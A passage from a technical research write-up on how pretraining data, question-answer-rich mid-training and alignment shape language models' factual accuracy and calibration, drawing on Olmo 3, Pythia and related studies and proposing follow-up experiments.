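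DPO and RLVR raised the ratio in only some models, and they rarely moved it across 1. This might mean that pretraining largely determines which kind of example dominates. Testing this would require the same measurement on base models, using an index of each model's pretraining corpus.

### Sorting the test items

Before comparing checkpoints, sort the test items into three groups.

| Group | Rule |
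|---|---|
| Leaked | A training document contains the question and its answer in the same words, apart from formatting |
| Paraphrased | A training document asks the same question in other words or another language and gives the answer |
| Clean | Neither search finds such a document, though the corpus may well state the fact |

True and false statements from the same pair should stay together, in whichever of their two groups is more contaminated. The results should also include the stage at which each leak enters, because a question that appears only in the mid-training data is still clean for the stage-1 checkpoint.

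The paraphrase search needs to cover much more than 1% of the data. With a 1% sample, a question must have about 69 paraphrases in the corpus for the search to have an even chance of finding one. The search by Spiesberger and colleagues took about 380 GPU-hours, and embedding the full corpus would take roughly 100 times as long. At the same speed, embedding all of Olmo 3's mid-training data would take a little over 600 GPU-hours. For stage 1, a keyword search can find candidates for a language model to judge, although it will miss paraphrases that share few words with the question.

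A study should report the number of items, accuracy, AUROC and average confidence minus accuracy for each group at every checkpoint, and base its main conclusion on the clean group. Higher accuracy on leaked items doesn't prove that the model memorized them, because they may be easier. In CodeForces, for example, the easier problems were more likely to have duplicates. Comparing how much each group changes over the stage where the leak entered is more informative.

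If many items from a benchmark leaked, the remaining items may not be safe to use as the clean group, as the MuSR results suggest. Newly written questions on the same subjects provide a check. There should be several hundred of them, because the AUROC for a group of 100 would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.10, wide enough to hide most differences between stages.

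## Estimating what general pretraining contributes

Olmo 3's stage-1 checkpoint has trained on web pages, papers and code, with no deliberately added question sets. If it ranks true statements above false ones on clean test items, that ability came from general pretraining. If its confidence also matches its accuracy, the cause could be either the text or the training objective. Changing the corpus would change calibration if the text is the cause, but would have little effect if the objective is.

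### Why next-token training can produce calibration

Next-token loss is a proper scoring rule, so it favours accurate probabilities for single tokens. This doesn't obviously extend to whole answers, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that calibration over meanings also follows, provided the model can predict its own answers.

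Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the probability on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. We could multiply the probability of every string that expresses the favourite answer by 0.643 and rescale the total to 1. The favourite's share would fall to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, and the average loss per answer would fall by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

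The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The adjustment can depend only on the model's confidence in its most probable answer. Some such adjustment would therefore lower a poorly calibrated model's loss, and if it was easy to learn, the model should have learned it during training.

That last inference is an assumption with only partial theoretical support. It is fairly modest, since it requires only that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy for the network to learn, not that the model is close to the best possible one.

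The model writes one token at a time, which affects how easily it can learn an adjustment. To make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token. It can do this if it can already predict how its answer will turn out, even if it can't tell whether that answer is correct. The paper proves that a small circuit could then make the adjustment, given the model's confidence at each point in the answer, but it doesn't prove that training finds such a circuit.

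The reduction in loss from correcting an error also shrinks with the square of the error. In the example above, correcting a ten-point gap lowers the loss by 0.023 per answer, while correcting a one-point gap lowers it by about 0.0002. Removing small errors therefore does little to lower the overall training loss, especially when the errors are on kinds of question that are rare in the corpus.

### Three predictions and their tests

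The argument predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It assumes a proper loss, so it doesn't cover models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. It also predicts that chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, can be miscalibrated even in a base model. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the steps.

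*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt included five worked examples, and each model gave 50 sampled answers to every question. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Model and style of answer | Prediction | Result |
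|---|---|---|
| Base, a word or a sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | May be miscalibrated | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruct, all styles | May be miscalibrated | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

The underconfidence comes from how the paper measures confidence. Suppose 25 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 25 are scattered over many wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but the confidence is only 50%. If this happens on most questions, accuracy will be near 100% and average confidence will be far lower.

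The paper also tested whether five Qwen2.5 base models can predict their own answers, by training small add-on modules to predict the distribution of each model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. This is good support for the proposed mechanism, but it covers only one model family and one dataset. Chain-of-thought answers are harder to predict and worse calibrated, so they may account for much of the correlation.

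Base models from several developers were all well calibrated, which is fairly strong evidence that the objective matters more than the particular corpus. But none of these developers publishes its pretraining data. Their base models may also have trained on question-answer sets in mid-training, so the result might not hold for a stage-1 checkpoint. Running the same test on Olmo 3's stage-1 checkpoint would need no new training.

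The corpus still matters because the argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text. The paper gives TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, as a case where base models may be miscalibrated.

Overfitting could also harm calibration. Image classifiers are often overconfident, which the paper attributes to training that continues after their loss on new data starts to rise. Language-model developers normally stop before that point. But Olmo 3's mix repeats its highest-rated web text up to seven times, so calibration would be worth checking separately on facts that appear mainly in the repeated pages.

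### A calibrated model can still assert falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that good calibration can require a model to make false statements. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch. Roughly, when a model writes statements of this kind,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

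The share is the number of facts that appear only once in the training data, divided by the number of statements of this kind. If the share is 20%, a well-calibrated model will write false statements at least about 20% of the time, even if everything in its training data is true. The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as plausible falsehoods outnumber truths by a wider margin.

The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate. If a fifth of the statements in a large sample are facts that appear only once, the next statement has about a one-in-five chance of being a fact that isn't in the sample. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements outside its training data. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the much more numerous false ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. A model that repeated only statements from its training data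 would avoid this, but it would give those statements too much probability and would no longer be calibrated.

Calibration in this theorem describes how often a model writes statements, while ECE describes its confidence in answers to questions. A model with no information about someone's birthday is well calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365. Its ECE on such questions will also be close to zero, but a date sampled from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

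The theorem sets no such minimum for facts that appear many times in the training data, or for systematic facts such as sums. Test items should therefore include facts of different frequencies, since a low ECE on rare facts may only mean that the model's confidence is suitably low.

### Calibration across Pythia's sizes and checkpoints

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest detailed measurements on a fully open model family, Pythia. All Pythia models trained on the same text, the Pile, in the same order, so differences between the sizes can't come from the data.

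In three tasks, the models predicted a random token in held-out text from the Pile, the first token of a named entity in Wikipedia text, and the answer letter on MMLU.

On ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and size made little difference. On named entities, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, accuracy stayed close to chance at all sizes while ECE fell steadily.

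The larger models gave lower probabilities on MMLU, possibly because they had a weaker preference for particular letters. When accuracy is stuck near 25%, an overconfident model's ECE falls whenever its average confidence falls. This would be a simpler explanation than Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that the larger models were more aware of their limits.

The checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model are more informative. On ordinary text, ECE dropped very early in training and then stayed low, while accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be well calibrated long before it has learned most of what it will learn, which fits the explanation based on the training loss. On named entities, checkpoints from before step 1,000 did extremely badly.

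On MMLU, ECE fell for most of training and then rose at the final checkpoint, step 143,000. Zhu and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause. One checkpoint is too little evidence for that, and normal variation between checkpoints would explain the rise just as well.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that calibration over meanings doesn't depend on model size, perhaps because the named-entity test scores only one token in running text and the MMLU test requires skill with option letters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't publish training details. Repeating its method on Pythia or K2 Horizon would test the effect of size more directly.

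### Watching a model learn and forget a fact

The loss may explain calibration, but discrimination depends on which facts the model has retained. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by adding new facts to the training of OLMo, Ai2's first generation of models. They had GPT-4 write passages about invented people, places and institutions, so the facts could not already have been in the training data.

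They restarted training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, using OLMo's own data and optimizer settings. They then replaced a small part of some training batches with the invented passages. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. Others appeared only once.

After each step, the team measured the log-probability of a short phrase in three kinds of sentence. The first was copied from the passage, the second paraphrased it, and the third combined facts from several of its sentences. All three log-probabilities jumped after the model trained on a passage, then declined as training continued on other text. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for combined facts. The gains accumulated with repeated exposure.

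The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion one. But later checkpoints gained no more than early ones, so the models weren't getting better at learning facts as training went on. Chang and colleagues suggest that more pretraining data helps mainly by exposing the model to more facts, more often.

They call the forgetting a power law, though the formula they fit is logarithmic:

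loss of retained gain ≈ a · log(t₂/t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are numbers of training steps after the peak, and forgetting is faster when a is larger. The model loses as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

| Value of a for OLMo 7B | 500B tokens, exact copies | 500B tokens, paraphrases | 1.5T tokens, exact copies | 1.5T tokens, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
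| Paraphrased sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combined facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Exact copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot the copies faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were similar. However, at 1.5 trillion tokens, the model forgot combined facts faster when it had trained on paraphrases.

The model forgot facts from exact copies more slowly at the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint because the learning rate was lower there. When the team used the same constant learning rate at all three checkpoints, the difference disappeared. This supports the idea that facts seen late in training, when the learning rate is low, last longer than facts seen earlier.

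Chang and colleagues also propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact appears so rarely that the model forgets each gain before the next exposure, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. The original paper defines the threshold as a maximum interval between exposures, although Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes it in terms of repeated exposures. Chang and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from the fitted lines and expect it to vary between types of fact.

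The experiment deliberately changes the data, so it is good evidence that exposure causes the gains, but it doesn't measure whether the model can tell true statements from false ones. After training on a passage about an invented government of Mars, a model may give more probability to any phrase about Martian politics, true or false. A follow-up could pair each true ending with a false one from the same passage and track the difference between their log-probabilities. Sampling answers as well would show whether the model's confidence rises together with its accuracy as it learns a fact.

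### Entity frequency and OLMo 2's answers

For real facts, researchers can count how often names appear in a corpus and compare the counts with a model's answers. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) uses relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage. "Is A married to B?" and "Is B married to A?" are about the same fact, so a difference between the answers can't come from one fact being harder.

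Researchers searched Dolma 1.7, an 11-terabyte Ai2 corpus, for all the names of each person or place. They then asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct about couples in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times.

| Mentions of the less common name | Recognized with the common name first | Recognized with the less common name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
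| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Over 100,000 (both names common) | 66.6% | 67.3% |

The gap shrank as the less common name became more frequent, and it was not significant when both names were common. Siblings showed a similar pattern. For places that share a border, order made little difference, but recognition rose from 14.7% for the rarest names to 67.4% when both were common.

He and colleagues suggest that famous names more often come first in sentences, so the model has been trained more often to predict the rarer name from the common one. This is plausible, but the counts don't test it because they record how often each name appears, not where in a sentence it appears.

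A larger problem is that all the facts in the test were true. The model may be more inclined to say "yes" whenever a famous name comes first, even to false claims, and we can't rule this out without a false alarm rate. He and colleagues also tried up to 36 combinations of names for each fact and counted the fact as recognized if the model said "yes" to any of them, which gives a model that often says "yes" many chances to succeed.

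Dolma 1.7 also isn't OLMo 2's own pretraining mix, so the counts are only estimates. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar asymmetry, which suggests that names common in one large web corpus tend to be common in others. The estimates are probably good enough to sort names into broad frequency groups, but not to determine whether a model has seen a particular obscure name.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) found that rarity also affects how often assistants decline to answer. They compared real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma 1.7 with invented ones. Across eight models and several kinds of question, the rate of declining for rare concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for invented ones, while the rate for common concepts had a correlation of only 0.32 with it. Frequency may therefore influence whether a model treats a concept as familiar, but every model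 tested was an assistant, so alignment may have shaped this behaviour.

A better test for pretraining would use Olmo 3's stage-1 checkpoint and counts from Dolma 3 Mix. For each real couple, the researcher could make a false claim by replacing the less common name with another of similar frequency, then calculate AUROC within each frequency group. Testing the later checkpoints on the same items would show whether the effect of frequency was already present at the end of stage 1. If later training closes the gap for rare names, the researcher should check whether those names appear in that training data.

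### What changing the corpus does to confidence

*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared corpora directly by pretraining models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixes, then applying SFT to each model. Each mix combined code and reference material with one of three web collections, which made up 65%, 45% or 25% of the mix. The collections were RefinedWeb, which has little quality filtering; FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages that look educational; and DCLM, which uses a model to rate quality.

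Fan and colleagues conclude that strict educational filtering can preserve or improve accuracy while worsening calibration. The table shows how results before SFT change when FineWeb-Edu replaces RefinedWeb. Language inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The confidence measure, r, is the correlation between average accuracy and average confidence across the tests in a category.

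| Change with FineWeb-Edu | 240M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference, accuracy | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Language inference, r | −0.80 | +0.16 |
| Science questions, accuracy | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |

At 240 million parameters, r for language inference fell from 0.68 to −0.12. On science questions, FineWeb-Edu improved accuracy at both sizes and lowered r only slightly.

But r doesn't measure calibration in the sense of ECE. If a model's accuracy on three tests is 40%, 50% and 60%, and its average confidence is 80%, 90% and 100%, its r is a perfect 1, although it is overconfident by 40 points on every test. If another model has accuracies of 50%, 51% and 52% and average confidences of 52%, 51% and 50%, its r is −1, although confidence and accuracy never differ by more than two points. r also doesn't compare the model's confidence on right answers with its confidence on wrong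 ones, so a negative value doesn't mean that the model is more confident when it is wrong.

The language inference category has only four tests, so each r is calculated from four data points. One of those tests has just 56 questions, and its accuracy could have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. Both changes also reversed direction at the larger size. These results are weak evidence that educational filtering harms confidence, but they are a good reason to measure the effect properly.

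The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web text either, because the RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu mixes use different code collections, and code makes up 25% to 45% of each mix. Comparing FineWeb-Edu with DCLM would be cleaner, since they share a code collection. The amount of training is also unclear. Fan and colleagues give 12 billion tokens for the smaller model and 52 billion for the larger, but the steps and batch size they list for both come to about 210 billion.

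Their results do suggest that a corpus's effect on confidence can outlast SFT. For each test, they correlated the nine models' average confidence before SFT with their average confidence afterwards. The mean correlation was about 0.7 at 240 million parameters and 0.4 at 1 billion. Average confidence can persist whether or not it matches accuracy, so these correlations don't show whether calibration persists.

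Ai2's DataDecide suite (Magnusson et al., 2025) is a better starting point for measuring the effect of the corpus. It contains models trained on 25 corpora with the same recipe, at sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. *DataDecide* tests whether small experiments can identify the best corpus for a larger model. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two corpora at 1 billion about 80% of the time. The paper compares corpora by accuracy and by the probability the models assigned to answers, neither of which measures calibration.

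A researcher could run the released 1-billion-parameter models on one fixed set of factual questions and calculate each model's AUROC, ECE and average confidence minus accuracy. Differences between the three seeds estimate chance variation, so a difference between corpora would count only if it were clearly larger. If the loss is the main source of calibration, AUROC should vary more than ECE across the 25 corpora, relative to this chance variation.

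These models trained on at most 100 billion tokens, under 2% of Olmo 3's stage 1, so they will have learned few rare facts. The questions should therefore mostly cover common facts. The most informative pair of corpora would be worth testing again at a larger size.

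## Estimating what question-answer-rich mid-training contributes

Olmo 3 improves on factual tests between the end of stage 1 and the released base model. About a fifth of the mid-training text consists of questions and instructions, but comparing the two checkpoints measures the combined effect of everything that happened in between, so it does not isolate the effect of that text. Even if the questions and answers did help, they could have either added facts or made it easier for the model to use facts it already had.

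### Truth-probe error from stage to stage

Wu and Wei trained truth probes on checkpoints from several points in Olmo 3's training, using statements from Wikidata. They paired true statements with false ones. For example, the partner of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" names the Marine Corps instead. The false answer is always true of some other subject, which keeps it plausible. The test set covers different types of fact from the training set, so a probe can't succeed by learning which answers are common for one type.

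The table gives the probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, after training on a million labelled statements.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.177 (step 15,000) |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of mid-training | 0.105 | – |
| Released base | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After alignment | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Mid-training increased the 7B model's training tokens by only 1.7%, but it removed 30% of the remaining error. Almost all of stage 1, which ran to trillions of tokens, had removed 47%. A little more training of the same kind could hardly have had such a large effect, so the cause must be the new text, the change in learning rate, or both.

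The long-document stage brought no further improvement. The 7B model's error rose slightly, from 0.105 to 0.111, although two thirds of the text came from the mid-training mix and some of the rest included lists of true or false claims. This is weak evidence against the idea that more training on such material keeps improving how well the model internally separates true from false.

Alignment lowered the error a little more, and SFT accounts for nearly all of that drop. Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's turn, a format that aligned models have seen far more often in training than base models, so the drop may partly reflect familiarity. When the probe was trained on only 1,000 labels, alignment lowered the 7B model's error much more, from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16. A probe trained on few labels does well when the relevant information is easy to find in the activations, so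 alignment seems to have done more to make that information easier to read than to add to it. It would be worth making the same comparison between small and large numbers of labels before and after mid-training.

The probe results overstate what every checkpoint knows, because some statements can be judged from spelling cues. For statements about people's given names, a simple classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 from these cues, since the name often appears in the subject.

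The other weakness is that mid-training may have repeated many of the facts in the test. Wiki-to-RCQA, the set of questions about Wikipedia passages, has 3.0 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in all of stage 1. Because Ai2 published the data, a researcher could sort the test statements by whether their subject appears in Wiki-to-RCQA and compute the error for each group. If the error dropped only for subjects that appear there, that would suggest mid-training added knowledge.

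### What else changes during mid-training

Mid-training also lowers the learning rate, which usually improves the model, and adds mathematics and code, which make up more of the mix than the questions do. This other material can lower factual scores. In a 5-billion-token test by Ettinger and colleagues, MMLU accuracy was 55.2% with web text alone and 53.7% with synthetic reasoning data added. The net change over mid-training could therefore understate the benefit of the question-answer data.

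Averaging the weights of several runs is a smaller problem for factual scores. Ettinger and colleagues list the separate mid-training runs behind the merged models:

| MMLU (%) | End of stage 1 | Separate mid-training runs | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.8 | 63.1, 63.8, 63.8 | 63.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 72.3 | 75.5, 74.0, 74.3, 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 71.7 | 75.9, 76.3 | 76.9 |

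Merging two runs contributed 0.8 of the 5.2 points gained for Olmo 3 32B, measured against the average of the two runs. In mathematics it contributed 3.6 points. Its effect on calibration may not be equally small, because merging can change how sharply a model concentrates its probabilities even when its top answer stays the same. This issue doesn't arise with Olmo 3 7B, because Ai2 didn't merge runs for it.

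Mid-training doesn't always raise factual scores. The fully open K2-V2 70B scored 77.1 on questions without answer options after pretraining, but only 69.4 after its first mid-training stage. Its MMLU score barely moved (75.2 to 74.9), so a researcher looking only at MMLU would have missed the drop. The model recovered most of the loss in later stages.

### Microanneals as the better control

A microanneal removes the learning-rate problem because the run with the candidate dataset and the web-only run start from the same checkpoint and follow the same learning-rate schedule. In the standard version, both runs use 10 billion tokens, so the difference between their results measures the effect of replacing 5 billion tokens of web text with the candidate data.

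Ai2 chose its three sets of synthetic questions partly on the basis of these tests.

| Dataset | Multiple choice outside science | Questions without options | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-to-Flashcards (5B tokens) | Over 2 points higher | 0.9 lower | MMLU 3.2 higher; ARC school science 2.6 higher |
| Wiki-to-RCQA (4.2B tokens) | – | Nearly 2 points higher | Gains concentrated in DROP, SQuAD and CoQA |
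| Nemotron question-answer pairs | 1.9 higher | 1.5 higher | No change in science multiple choice |

The first two comparisons use ordinary web-only runs as the baseline. Nemotron's baseline was web pages from the top 5% by quality score, which is harder to beat, so its gains probably underestimate what it would add to average web text.

The two Olmo 3 32B mid-training runs used different random seeds, and their scores differed by 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 on multiple choice outside science. The three OLMo 2 7B runs spanned 0.7 points on MMLU. The 3.2-point gain is well outside this variation between runs, but the 0.9-point loss on questions without options is only slightly outside it and so less certain. Shorter runs on other checkpoints may vary more, and Ettinger and colleagues give no error bars for the microanneals.

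The Olmo 3 report also uses different baselines for different figures. It gives the gains from mathematical data relative to the checkpoint before the microanneal, so the 38.2-point gain on GSM8K from OLMo 2's mathematical data includes whatever the falling learning rate and the web text contributed. Comparing that number with the 3.2 points from Reddit-to-Flashcards would exaggerate the difference between the datasets.

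Microanneal gains can't be added up to predict the result of full mid-training, because each dataset makes up as much as half the tokens in its own test, while all the synthetic questions together make up 14% of the final mix. The model may also learn some of the same things from different datasets.

Ettinger and colleagues ran two full-length tests, each on 100 billion tokens, that resemble the real mid-training stage more closely. One mix had more web text, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces. The other had more mathematics, code and reasoning traces and kept some web text, but had no questions or instructions.

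| Score after mid-training | No questions or instructions | Final mix | More questions, instructions and web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science multiple choice | 62.5 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| Other multiple choice | 69.6 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Questions without options | 65.9 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 60.8 | 57.3 | 27.5 |

Leaving out the questions and instructions lowered scores on the two general groups of tests by 7 or 8 points. Part of that drop could come from the extra mathematics and code that took their place. Increasing the question share beyond the final mix made almost no difference, so the model seems to have learned most of what it can from this data with the amount Ai2 used.

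### Controlled mid-training on smaller models

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) reached a less favourable result for question-answer data. They pretrained models with Pythia's architecture, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on 128 billion tokens of C4, a standard web corpus, and at some point began mixing in specialized text. The control run continued on C4 for the same number of tokens, with all other settings the same.

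They then fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets and measured its loss on held-out examples. This tests whether mid-training gives a better starting point for SFT. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over five fine-tuning seeds.

| Text added in mid-training | Loss after fine-tuning on SciQ (science questions) | On GSM8K (mathematics) | On Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
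| None (C4 only) | 1.858 | 0.942 | 2.174 |
| General knowledge questions and dialogue, 20% | 1.856 | 0.943 | 2.174 |
| FLAN instructions, 5% | 1.856 | 0.942 | 2.174 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 1.876 | 0.851 | 2.175 |
| Code, 20% | 1.873 | 0.927 | 1.888 |

Code data lowered the loss on code by 0.286, so the model gave the correct next token about 33% more probability on average (e^0.286 ≈ 1.33). The general knowledge data lowered the loss on science questions by 0.002, which is about 0.2% more probability.

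A shortage of knowledge data can't explain this. The data entered training at step 40,000 of about 61,000 and made up a fifth of the text from then on. This was roughly 9 billion tokens, or 7% of all the model's training data. By comparison, questions and instructions make up about 0.3% of Olmo 3's base training through the end of mid-training.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the texts are. For each mix M and fine-tuning dataset T they calculated

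advantage = similarity(M, T) − similarity(C4, T)

where the similarity depends only on how often each token occurs. At 70 million parameters this number had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning. Code uses very different tokens from web pages, so a model that has trained mostly on C4 has much to gain from seeing some before fine-tuning. Science questions use ordinary English, which C4 already supplies.

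A measure of token frequencies can't detect question-and-answer structure, which is the relevant feature here. The experiment also measures loss averaged over many tokens, which can stay level even if the loss changes on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right. So the experiment is good evidence that this data doesn't make the model much better prepared for SciQ, but it doesn't contradict Ai2's accuracy gains before fine-tuning.

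Liu and colleagues also varied when the code data was introduced and its share of the training data, using their two smallest models. An 80% share worked best when it started early and did much worse than a 10% share when it started late. If the same holds for questions, a microanneal in which they make up half the tokens near the end of training could underestimate the effect of a smaller share.

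### New facts or better use of old ones

The evidence so far fits two explanations, which lead to different predictions. Question-answer data may contain facts the model had not learned or had partly forgotten. Or it may train the model to retrieve facts it has already learned when asked a question, and to answer in the expected form.

| Test | If the data adds facts | If it teaches retrieval or format |
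|---|---|---|
| Facts that the added data doesn't mention | No gain | Gain |
| More data of the same kind | Keeps helping | Soon levels off |
| Fine-tuning both models on questions afterwards | The advantage remains | The advantage shrinks |
| Scoring true and false endings of plain sentences | Gain | Smaller gain, or none |

Several of the results fit the second column. The benefit levels off in the full-length runs, and on SciQ it nearly vanishes once every model has been fine-tuned on questions, although the knowledge data may not have covered SciQ's facts.

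Reddit-to-Flashcards, a set of multiple-choice questions, raised scores on multiple-choice tests but not on questions without options. New facts should have helped with both. The gains from Wiki-to-RCQA come mainly from tests that supply a passage containing or supporting the answer, so they mostly reflect better reading of the prompt.

Ai2's choices among the Nemotron data also suggest that the question-answer format itself helps. Besides question-answer pairs, the collection contains subsets that extract knowledge from web pages or present it as lists. In microanneals, these subsets did worse than natural web text, and only the question-answer pairs did well enough to include. If the model mainly lacked facts, a condensed list of facts ought to have helped. But a different rewriting process produced each subset, so the subsets may differ in quality as well as form.

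Comparing OLMo 2 with Olmo 3 gives a further hint about what question-answer data contributes. OLMo 2's mid-training data included instructions and forum answers but no synthetic multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The table shows the average result of the separate mid-training runs, to exclude the effect of merging.

| Gain from mid-training (points) | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
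|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice outside science | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Questions without options | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

At both sizes, Olmo 3 gained over 2 points more than the other family on multiple-choice questions, but no more on questions without options. We would expect this if the new questions mostly taught the multiple-choice format. The two families differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the microanneal result.

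The truth probe's result is harder to explain this way. Its error fell by 30% even though it reads activations on plain statements, where skill with option letters doesn't help. The falling learning rate or the Wikipedia facts in Wiki-to-RCQA might explain the drop, or answering many questions might lead a network to represent truth more clearly. Running a probe at the end of a microanneal would distinguish the learning-rate explanation from the other two, and the sorting by subject described above would help distinguish those two from each other.

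#### What repeated documents add

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much a model gains from new documents during mid-training. On their benchmark, models write step-by-step instructions for tasks such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. An 8-billion-parameter judge model then checks the instructions for any failure that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.5% of a sample.

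They continued training Olmo 3 from the end of stage 1 for 10 billion tokens and controlled how often particular how-to documents appeared. They then tested the model on 2,700 procedures from those documents for each level of exposure. The perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point in the document.

| Times each document appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
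|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, procedures without a critical failure (%) | 14.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| 32B, perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32B, procedures without a critical failure (%) | 33.3 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 38.1 | 37.9 |

One exposure produced nearly all the benefit, 3.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. Gains this large are unlikely to come from sampling error alone. Nine more exposures brought the model close to reciting the documents but didn't improve its instructions. Mid-training can therefore add some usable knowledge, but fitting the training text much more closely doesn't mean the model can use more of it.

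These documents were ordinary web text and the test was about procedures, so the result doesn't directly apply to questions about facts. Partial learning is also hard to detect, because a procedure fails if a single step is missing.

The same work offers evidence that learning the format does not fully explain progress on its benchmark. Across five OLMo training runs, errors such as repeated steps or the wrong number of steps became less common early in pretraining and then levelled off, while the score kept rising. Chang and colleagues also applied one alignment recipe to checkpoints from different points in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. SFT added 3.4 to 5.4 points whichever checkpoint it started from, while the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points a tenth of the way through pretraining to 20.3 at the end.

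This design would suit question-answer data too. A researcher could run the same question-answer microanneal from an early, a middle and a late stage-1 checkpoint, and compare each run with a web-only run from the same checkpoint. If the data teaches the model to retrieve what it has stored, the gain should grow with the amount stored. If it teaches only the format, or adds facts that none of the checkpoints has, the gain should depend much less on the starting checkpoint. Every run would need the same learning-rate schedule.

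#### Synthetic facts

Invented facts allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows exactly which facts the model was trained on and in what form. Liu and colleagues cite one such experiment, from *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). It used synthetic Wikipedia-style data, and adding question-and-answer text to pretraining improved the model's results after fine-tuning.

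The informative comparison in this kind of experiment is between facts that come with questions and facts that don't. Imagine that a corpus contains short biographies of 1,000 invented people and questions about 500 of them. Suppose the questions improve the model's answers about the other 500. The facts about those people appear only in their biographies, so the questions must have helped the model to store the facts in a more usable way or to find them when asked.

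Olmo 3's synthetic questions, however, arrive after nearly six trillion tokens, when the model has already learned most of its facts. Questions that appear throughout pretraining can influence how a model stores each new fact, so their benefit may not carry over to questions added late. Researchers could test late questions by starting from Olmo 3's stage-1 checkpoint. They would train it briefly on web text that includes the invented biographies, add questions about some of the people in a second run, and then test the model only on the others.

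### Calibration across the boundary

The microanneal results are accuracies, Liu and colleagues measured loss, Wu and Wei measured the ranking of statements, and *How2Everything* counts successful procedures. All of these measures can improve while calibration gets worse, and there are reasons to expect calibration to change in either direction.

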